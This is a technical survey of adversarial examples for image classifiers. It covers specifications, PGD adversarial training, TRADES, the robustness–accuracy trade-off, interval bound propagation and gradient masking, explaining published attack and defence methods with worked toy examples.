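# Adversarial examples in deep learning: training on them and testing specifications with them

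## Adversarial examples, specifications and the two uses

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers use such inputs in two ways. They train networks on them, hoping to make the networks harder to break, and they use them as tests to show where the function a network has learned differs from what its designers wanted.

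A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed list of classes. For an image, x is a long list of pixel values, about 150,000 for a colour picture 224 pixels on a side. The network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal, so crossing the boundary changes the answer. A norm measures the size of a change δ to the input. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that change. The perturbation set is the set of changes that an attacker may make. Very often it is every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for some small ε fixed in advance, which gives a ball around x (in the L∞ norm, a box).

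*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind research post, gives a typical example. A network labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. It labels a second image, which differs from the first by at most 0.0078 in each pixel, as a race car, also with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that difference is two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

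Part of the explanation is that small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. Random changes of plus or minus 0.0078 mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 3w. If the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the score shifts by 1,170w. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this linear view in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to design a fast attack that moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. Real networks are not linear, but the attack works on a wide variety of them, and the researchers took this as evidence that the networks are close enough to linear over short distances.

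### What Szegedy and colleagues reported

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Researchers had assumed, mostly without checking, that a network that generalises well would give the same class to all images very close to a training image, because a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which the network's output f(x + r) was l and x + r was still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the label l, adjusting the weighting until the network returned l.

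The search succeeded on every sample for every network tested. The networks included small classifiers of handwritten digits (trained on MNIST, a standard set with 60,000 training images) and AlexNet, a large network for classifying photographs. AlexNet classified one set of altered photographs of assorted subjects all as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065. Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, while changes chosen by the search reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

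The examples also carried over from one network to another, which was more surprising. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Images built to fool a network trained on one half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half. When the perturbations were scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. These networks were small and non-convolutional, and the effect was modest without the scaling. Still, the transfer is hard to reconcile with the idea that each adversarial example is an accident of one training run.

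This first paper already contains both uses. Szegedy and colleagues interpreted the examples as "blind spots" in the learned function and also trained networks on them. A small digit-classification network trained on a constantly refreshed pool of these examples reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout (both standard ways to limit overfitting). The gain appeared only when they also altered the outputs of the hidden layers. It was a gain in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly, which is different from resistance to attack.

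### Three things that can disagree

An engineer can write down exactly what counts as correct for a sorting program, but Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, think it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. For example, an engineer can state precisely that an automatic braking system must keep the car some minimum distance from obstacles, but nobody can define that precisely which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian.

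Designers train and test a network against a written substitute for the behaviour they want. The intended specification is the behaviour they want on every relevant input. The stated specification is what training or testing encodes, namely the labelled data, the loss and any rule about permitted perturbations. The learned function is the trained network's input-output behaviour. These terms correspond closely to the "ideal", "design" and "revealed" specifications in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021). In image classification, the intended specification is to classify any image correctly, and the stated specification is to misclassify as few as possible of a given set of labelled images.

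A failure can open up between any two of these.

- **Stated and learned.** The simplest linear digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues got 6.7% of its own training images wrong. It did not meet even the specification in its data.
- **Intended and stated.** Amazon built a tool to rate résumés and trained it on those of people the company had hired. As Rudner and Toner recount, it learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The learned function fitted the data well enough; the data encoded the wrong goal.
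- **Intended and learned.** The larger digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues made no errors at all on their training images, and the search broke them anyway. The labels covered 60,000 points and left everything between the points open.

The obvious fix for that last failure is to require the network to return the same class throughout a ball of radius ε around each training image. But the ball is a substitute for the real region of constant class, which is presumably larger and much less regular in shape. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, call such neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". People use small ones because everyone agrees that nothing inside them changes class.

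Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, formalize the difficulty using an oracle O that gives the true label of any input. In practice, O is a group of people. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x* built so that the network f gives the wrong label, f(x*) ≠ O(x*). No computer can evaluate O, so researchers use norm balls instead. When an attacker changes x to x*, the network can make two kinds of error. A sensitivity error occurs when the network's answer changes but the true label doesn't, as with the sloth. An invariance error occurs when the true label changes but the network's answer doesn't, as when someone turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 and the network still returns 3. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes these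 errors as too much sensitivity to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too much invariance to changes that matter.

A ball of fixed radius cannot rule out both errors. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. Pixel distance doesn't match human judgments of similarity well, so some images further away than ε* still belong to the original class. If the designers choose ε below ε*, the rule does not cover those images and the network may get them wrong, which is a sensitivity error. If they choose ε above ε*, the ball contains an image of another class, and a network that satisfies the rule must mislabel it. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the ball into an oracle-invariant set, where the true label stays the same, and an oracle-sensitive set, where it changes. A better distance measure would help,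 but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the task. With such a measure, copying the label of the nearest known image would classify everything correctly.

### An attack as a search for a counterexample

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long described a verification problem in terms of a system, the environment in which it operates and a specification that it must satisfy. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as the system and the attacker as the environment. An attack on x is then a search for an x* that meets three constraints: x* is an admissible input, its distance from x is at most α, and the network's behaviour at x* changes in the way the attacker wants. The network is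 robust at x if no such x* exists. The 2013 search is an instance of this in which admissible means that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the distance is ‖r‖₂, the wanted behaviour is f(x + r) = l, and the attacker makes α as small as possible.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a simpler form. A property consists of a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and the network satisfies it when every input in the first set produces an output in the second. An input that breaks the property is a counterexample. A verifier always finds a counterexample if one exists, so finding none proves that the network satisfies the property. A falsifier, such as an adversarial attack, finds counterexamples quickly but may miss some. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still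 uses essentially the same definition.

An attack that finds no adversarial examples therefore does not prove that none exist. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack, is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may find failures that this one missed. Goodfellow and Papernot similarly argue that testing shows that at least n inputs cause failure, while security requires knowing that at most n do.

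DeepMind's 2019 programme divides the work accordingly. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, and set three tasks:

- **Testing** searches for the worst case instead of sampling at random. Their own searches found failures of trained agents in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover.
- **Training** aims at networks that satisfy the specification as well as fitting the data. Their method, interval bound propagation, pushes the whole box of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer, which yields an outer limit on the possible outputs, and then trains the network to keep that limit within bounds.
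- **Proof** establishes that no input in the permitted set violates the specification. Their method can fail to prove a property that is true, but whatever it does prove holds for every permitted input.

Proof methods have improved a lot since then, but proof remains the hardest of these tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. In their competition, a tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong result. To check a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it and compare the numbers with the written property. In 2026 they stopped allowing any numerical tolerance on the input, because even slightly enlarging the permitted region can make a true property false.

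A formal counterexample violates the stated specification, but it may not violate the intended one, since nobody in that procedure looks at the picture. Kohli and colleagues blur this distinction by defining "specification" as "the intended functionality", though they also list learning specifications among the unsolved problems. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a guarantee means little in practice unless the specification is well designed. Yet *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that most verification research still concerns whether a model's output stays constant within a small ball around an input, because fuller specifications are often impractical to write.

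Testing some richer rules is feasible. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attacking rules such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", using small add-on classifiers that detect redness and octagons from the network's internal activity. An attack on the companion rule, that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign, could find an image that the network still labels a stop sign although the octagon detector no longer fires. An ordinary attack would miss that image because the network's label has not changed. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect such examples to be especially useful for retraining, but this is still a hypothesis.

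### The two uses as procedures

Adversarial training runs as a loop:

1. Take a training image x with its label y and search the perturbation set for a change δ that raises the loss.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss at x + δ, keeping the label y.
3. Repeat with other images, attacking the updated network each time.

The altered image is assumed to keep the label y. If the perturbation set contains an image whose true class is different, the loop trains the network to misclassify that image.

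Counterexample-guided repair, the formal-methods version of the loop, also keeps its specification fixed. It finds a counterexample, changes the weights until the network behaves correctly on all the counterexamples found so far, and searches again. Boetius and colleagues prove that this process ends for linear classifiers and show that it can go on forever for networks with an unbounded set of permitted inputs. They could not determine whether it always ends when the permitted inputs form a bounded ball around an image.

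An adversarial example can also serve as a specification probe, a test of the learned function. (Most of the literature speaks of adversarial testing, specification testing or falsification.) Probing takes a different course:

1. Search for an input on which the network may be wrong.
2. Have the oracle, usually a group of people, label it.
3. Compare that label with the one the stated specification requires and with the network's answer, to find out which of them is at fault.
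4. Change the data, the rule or the model accordingly.

Take a handwritten 3 that an attacker has altered, and a rule that the network must return 3 everywhere in the surrounding ball.

| Label from people | Label under the stated rule | Network's answer | What is at fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | The learned function (sensitivity error) | The model or its training |
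| 5 | 3 | 3 | The stated rule (invariance error) | The perturbation set |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | The stated rule; the network is right | The perturbation set |
| 3 | None, as the image lies outside the ball | 5 | A gap in the stated specification | The data, or the reach of the rule |

Adversarial training counts the network's correct answer of 5 as a failure and trains the network to stop giving it. Only the label people give the input shows that this is a mistake.

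Real diagnoses are less clear-cut than those in the table. People disagree about some images and find others unreadable, and a plain sensitivity error could mean that the network needs more data, more capacity or longer training. Simplifying a failing case can help identify the cause. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that navigated mazes as well as humans on average but failed completely on certain layouts. The agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls, which showed that the complexity of the maze was not the cause.

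Adversarial testing does not change a network's weights, so it cannot make the decision boundary more robust unless the network is then retrained. A fair comparison with adversarial training is therefore between two ways of retraining. The first keeps the perturbation set and labels fixed and uses all the available effort to find failures and train on them. The second uses part of that effort to have people judge the failures, revises the specification, data or labels based on their judgments, and then retrains. Both networks can then be tested with the same new attacks. The scoring has to use human labels and count both invariance and sensitivity errors, because a score computed only on the original perturbation set would favour the network trained on that set.

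## What the mathematics says about training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took over from the older field of robust optimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average over inputs x and their labels y. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter every input first:

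min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation set and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. The formula is also a complete specification. The network must assign the label y to every point x + δ that the attacker can reach, and there is no requirement for points further out. If the formula's value is close to zero, hardly any permitted change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

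That guarantee applies only to the exact solution, which nobody can compute for a deep network because the loss has many separate peaks as the input varies and many separate valleys as the weights vary. In practice, gradient searches approximate the maximum over inputs and the minimum over weights.

### One round of training

The attack that Mądry and colleagues use is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name it climbs the loss; the descent is on the loss with its sign reversed.) For an image x with label y and an L∞ ball of radius ε, one round goes as follows:

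1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. If any pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and call the result x′.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x′, still using the label y. Average it over a batch of images and move the weights a small distance against it.

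For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is a single step of size ε from x itself.

### A model with two weights

For a linear model, the whole procedure can be worked by hand. Suppose the model has weights (3, 1) and predicts + when 3x₁ + x₂ is positive. The input is (0.2, 0.1) with label +, and ε = 0.18 in the L∞ norm. The score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker reduces both features by 0.18, which subtracts 0.18 × (3 + 1) = 0.72. The new score is −0.02, so the model no longer predicts +.

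The attacked point is (0.02, −0.08). Under the usual logistic loss, step 5 adds a small positive multiple of that point to the weights, so the first weight rises and the second falls four times as fast. Training on the unaltered input would have added a multiple of (0.2, 0.1) and raised both weights. The second weight keeps falling until it reaches zero. If it went negative, the attacker would push x₂ up instead of down, and the next update would raise the weight again. The model therefore stops using the second feature, because its value of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.18 that the attacker can add or subtract.

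If we keep the first weight at 3 for simplicity, the hardened model has weights (3, 0). Its score on the original input is 0.6, and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.54, so the answer stays +.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the true label at (0.02, −0.08). If the true label depends only on the sign of the first feature, the point is a +, the old weights misclassified it, and the new weights fix a sensitivity error. If the true label follows the sign of 3x₁ + x₂, the point is a −, the old weights classified it correctly, and the new weights create an invariance error. The training procedure is the same in both cases, and the change counts as a repair either way, because the stated specification labels the whole box +.

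The choice of ε separates the two cases. If only the first feature matters, the nearest point of the other class is 0.2 away, so a box of radius 0.18 is safe. If 3x₁ + x₂ matters, the nearest point is 0.7/4 = 0.175 away, so the same box extends slightly into the other class. Nobody can calculate these distances for photographs.

### What a weak search trains

An attack finds a point in the ball where the loss is high, but not necessarily the highest, so the loss at that point is a lower bound on the inner maximum. Training can push this bound down either by reducing the loss throughout the ball or by reshaping it so that the attack misses the points where the loss is still high. The objective, as computed, does not favour the first over the second.

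Mądry and colleagues found a clear example of the second in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where they trained the same wide network in three ways and tested each version with ε = 8.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

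An evaluator who tried only FGSM would conclude that the network in the second row was almost immune. It even classifies the attacked images better than the unaltered ones. This effect, called label leaking, occurs because FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples and the network overfits to them. The attack uses the true label to compute its step, so the network can infer the label from the pattern the attack adds.

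None of this can happen to the two-weight model, because a single step of size ε lands exactly on the worst point. Mądry and colleagues note that FGSM is also a reasonable training attack on deep networks when ε is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear within the ball.

To test how far PGD can be trusted, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The loss peaks it found were far apart but very similar in height, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack will do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. Such peaks do exist in at least some small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 for which 200 steps of PGD with ten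 restarts at ε = 0.1 found no adversarial example. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network labelled 2. Longer searches also reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network, from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and twenty starts.

A separate problem is what the search maximises. Designers care about the number of wrong answers, but that number jumps instead of changing smoothly, so gradient methods cannot use it. The trainer and the attacker both use a smooth substitute, normally the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitute suits the trainer but not the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper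 bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error, but raising it need not raise the error.

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy can choose an altered image that the network classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Suppose the network gives one altered image probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of two others, and gives a second image 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for one wrong class. The losses are 0.92 and 0.80, so the attacker picks the first image, even though only the second is misclassified. This cannot happen with only two classes. To fix the problem, the attacker can maximise a quantity that tracks the error itself, such as the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy. The two then have different objectives, so the game between them is no longer zero-sum. According to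 *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the resulting algorithm achieves competitive robustness on CIFAR-10 without the usual heuristics. This is a modest practical gain, which suggests that the flaw, though real, is not the main obstacle to robustness.

### Whether the weight update lowers the worst-case loss

Step 5 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights can also change which image is worst. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem (1967). If a single δ maximises the loss, and the loss is smooth in the weights, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at that δ. Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger corollary, that a small step against the gradient at *any* maximising δ lowers the worst-case loss.

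The corollary is false. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample showing that such a step may raise the worst-case loss. This can happen when two altered images tie for the highest loss. Suppose the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step in the direction (−2, −1), directly against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss rises. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example does not guarantee that it becomes less sensitive to the others.

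Latorre and colleagues' method combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. In this case, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training. But they report that ordinary PGD training still does better on networks with the usual components (ReLU units and batch normalisation), and that current theory cannot explain why.

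Even the correct form of the theorem does not strictly cover real training. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, networks with ReLU units are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds local maxima of the loss, which may not be global. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is approximate, but adds that the method seems to work well against the kind of perturbation used in training. The evidence that the update works is therefore experimental, namely that the loss on attacked training images falls steadily during training.

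Linear models have a guarantee that deep networks lack, because a linear model's loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A step against this subgradient may raise that loss, but a small enough step brings the weights closer to the best ones.

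However, the steps have to be small. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study the version in which each side makes its best possible reply to the other's last move. They prove that this can fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust. In the two-weight model, for example, if the attacker moves x₂ to −0.08 and the trainer then optimises fully against that fixed point, the second weight becomes strongly negative. The attacker replies by moving x₂ to 0.28, the trainer makes the weight strongly positive, and the cycle repeats.

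Finally, even the best solution to the min-max problem can still have a high loss. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks classified images accurately after ordinary training. When trained against PGD, the same networks gave every image the same label, which left no decision boundary for an attacker to cross.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

A network can fail under attack because it was wrong to begin with, or because it was right but too close to its decision boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two for a classifier with two classes. The natural error is the share of inputs that it misclassifies before any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error is exactly the sum:

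robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the two-weight model, the original weights classify the input correctly, but their boundary is 0.175 away, which is less than the ε of 0.18, so the input counts towards the boundary error. With weights (3, 0), the boundary is 0.2 away, so the input no longer counts.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For a network that outputs f(x), it minimises the average of

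L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term brings the model's output on the unaltered image closer to the image's label. The second brings the output on the attacked image closer to the output on the unaltered image, which moves the decision boundary away from the data. The inner search again uses PGD, but it starts from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so the search would not move.

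The second term doesn't contain the label, so TRADES can use unlabelled images. But when the network is wrong about x, the second term pushes it towards the same wrong answer throughout the ball, and only the first term counteracts this. The parameter 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly ten points.

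Zhang and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind gives an upper bound on robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution and every classifier. The theorem requires the exact inner maximum, but the algorithm approximates it with about ten steps of PGD and drops one of the theorem's transformations for convenience, so the bound does not carry over to the networks it trains. The proof of tightness shows only that the bound is almost exact for some distribution, so the bound could still be loose for photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured a gap of less than 0.007 on handwritten 1s and 3s, but that task is very easy, and they estimated the worst case using PGD.

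They also give a toy example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Stripes of width ε divide the line from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between + and − from stripe to stripe. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 and a robust error of 100%, because a move of ε can always reach a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers + has a natural error and a robust error of 50%, so it is less accurate but more robust.

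But the perfect classifier is right at every point on the line, including those an attacker chooses. Its robust error is 100% only because the error is measured against the input's original label, even after the attacker has moved the input to a point where the true label is different. Robustness conflicts with accuracy in this example because ε is too large, and the sensible response is to reduce it.

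### The trade-off theorem and the replies to it

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in a model where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and equals −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

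A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of many predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, making it clearly more accurate than the strong feature. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This change is tiny compared with each feature's natural spread, but it shifts the average to around −0.03y, so its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time.

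The theorem holds for every classifier, regardless of how much data it is trained on. If the clean error is at most e, the robust accuracy is at most e × p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

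The proof depends on two groups of inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Without an attacker, inputs whose strong feature is + and whose weak features look like those of class − are mostly members of class − whose strong feature is wrong, as it is for 5% of that class. With an attacker, members of class + look exactly the same whenever their strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier has to give both groups the same answers, so each correct answer in the first group is a wrong answer in the second, which is 19 times larger.

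Adversarial training has the same effect on the weak features in this model as it had on the second weight earlier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) gets over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy when trained normally, but gets p on both when trained on the adversarial loss. They found a similar pattern on real handwritten 5s and 7s, where a normally trained linear classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation.

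The result holds only if all of its assumptions do. The strong feature must be imperfect, because with p = 1 it would be enough by itself. The attacker must be able to reverse all the other useful features at once, within ε. The true label must still be y after the attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that last assumption. It works through a two-feature version of the model and concludes that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples, under a definition that requires the original class to remain the most likely one at the altered point. The same holds in the version with 10,000 weak features. When the strong feature is + and the weak ones average −0.03, the data distribution favours class − by more than three million to one. On this view, a classifier that answers − there is right, even though its answer counts as an error in the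 theorem.

The correct reading depends on what the label refers to. In a spam filter, the label y refers to the sender's purpose, and a spammer who swaps a few hundred words is still sending spam, so the trade-off between accuracy and security is real. When the label is a judgment about the input, such as which digit an image shows, it can change with the input, and the theorem then describes a conflict between accuracy and a mistaken specification. People's labels for photographs do survive small pixel changes, so the theorem's relevance to photographs depends on whether networks really rely on features like the weak ones in the model.

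*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that images of different classes in standard image benchmarks are always more than 2ε apart. The balls of radius ε around them therefore do not overlap, so a function that gives every point in a ball the label of its central image is both accurate and robust. The paper concludes that the trade-off on these benchmarks is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods.

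This is a good argument that a suitable function exists for the images in the benchmark, but a weaker argument that training could find one. Samples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would easily pass the separation test, because with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, compared with 2ε = 0.12. Yet the theorem rules out any classifier that is both accurate and robust on fresh samples from that distribution. *A Closer Look* acknowledges that its results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Its argument relies on very close images being too rare to appear in the test sets.

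Tsipras and colleagues present their theorem as only a possible explanation of the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. They also address the objection that people seem to be both accurate and robust. They reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still rely on such features, and would then lose accuracy when training takes the features away. Both claims are about real data, so a theorem about normal distributions cannot settle them.

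### Training on a guaranteed bound

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a network can learn to defeat the attack without becoming robust. Training to reduce an upper bound avoids this problem, because the worst-case loss cannot exceed the bound. Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues developed into a practical training method, computes such a bound directly, without running an attack during training.

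Interval bound propagation carries the box of permitted inputs through the layers, keeping a centre μ and a radius r for each value. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed from its entries. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval.

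On the two-weight model, this gives the exact worst case. The centre is 0.7 and the radius is 3 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.18 = 0.72, so the score lies between −0.02 and 1.42, and an attacker can reach both ends. With weights (3, 0), the interval runs from 0.06 to 1.14, which proves that the answer is + throughout the box.

The bound becomes looser with more layers because each layer's box treats the units as if they could vary independently. Suppose two hidden units both copy x₁, which ranges from 0.02 to 0.38, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always 0. Interval arithmetic pairs the top of one range with the bottom of the other and returns −0.36 to 0.36. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, and in a deep network trained in the ordinary way the final interval is usually too wide to prove anything.

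Gowal and colleagues' main finding is that training can remove much of the slack. They build a pessimistic set of scores, taking the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible for every other class, and minimise

κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the pessimistic scores)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its target. The gradual increase in ε proved necessary. Computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. On a small digit network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with interval bounds and 8.5 with seven-step PGD.

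A comparison with a much slower exact solver shows how loose the interval method's bounds remained. For digits at ε = 0.3, the interval method gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the error rate under any possible attack, and the solver gave 8.05%. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the bounds were 55.88% and 49.98%. These networks had been trained to suit the interval method, so the close agreement does not extend to networks trained in other ways.

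Interval training makes a network fit the data less well, because it has to favour weights that make the bound tight as well as weights that classify correctly. The effect was severe on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which Gowal and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels. With ε = 1/255, the interval-trained network got 84% of the unaltered images wrong, compared with 52% for a PGD-trained one. Its error under attack was between 90.9%, the error PGD achieved, and 93.9%, the upper bound. Attacks showed that the PGD-trained network's error was at least 70%, and no upper bound below 100% was available. The interval-trained network has the better guarantee but is almost certainly the worse classifier. Later verification methods give tighter bounds, but in 2018 a proof of this kind for photographs had very little practical use.

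A guarantee also covers only the boxes checked around particular test images. We have only a statistical estimate of how often the property holds around new images, as with ordinary test accuracy. The proof applies only to the stated specification. If the true label follows 3x₁ + x₂, the interval from 0.06 to 1.14 proves that the hardened model gives the wrong answer at (0.02, −0.08).

The same arithmetic can check a revised rule, because the box doesn't need equal sides. If people look at the attacked point and call it a −, and the designers therefore cut the permitted change in the second feature from 0.18 to 0.1, the attacker can lower the original score of 0.7 by at most 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. The original weights (3, 1) then satisfy the specification without retraining.

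## Attack benchmarks for hardened image classifiers

Few networks that classify photographs have a useful proof of robustness, so most claims about their robustness are based on attacks. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. For several years researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, and many of the robustness figures they published were much too high.

### Defences that hide the gradient

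PGD and similar attacks need a gradient to follow. A defence can make the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary, an effect known as gradient masking. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and its designers multiply all its scores by 100. The order of the scores stays the same for every image, so the decision boundary doesn't move and all the adversarial examples remain. But the second class now has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed cross-entropy loss is then flat, and an attack that tries to increase it makes no progress.

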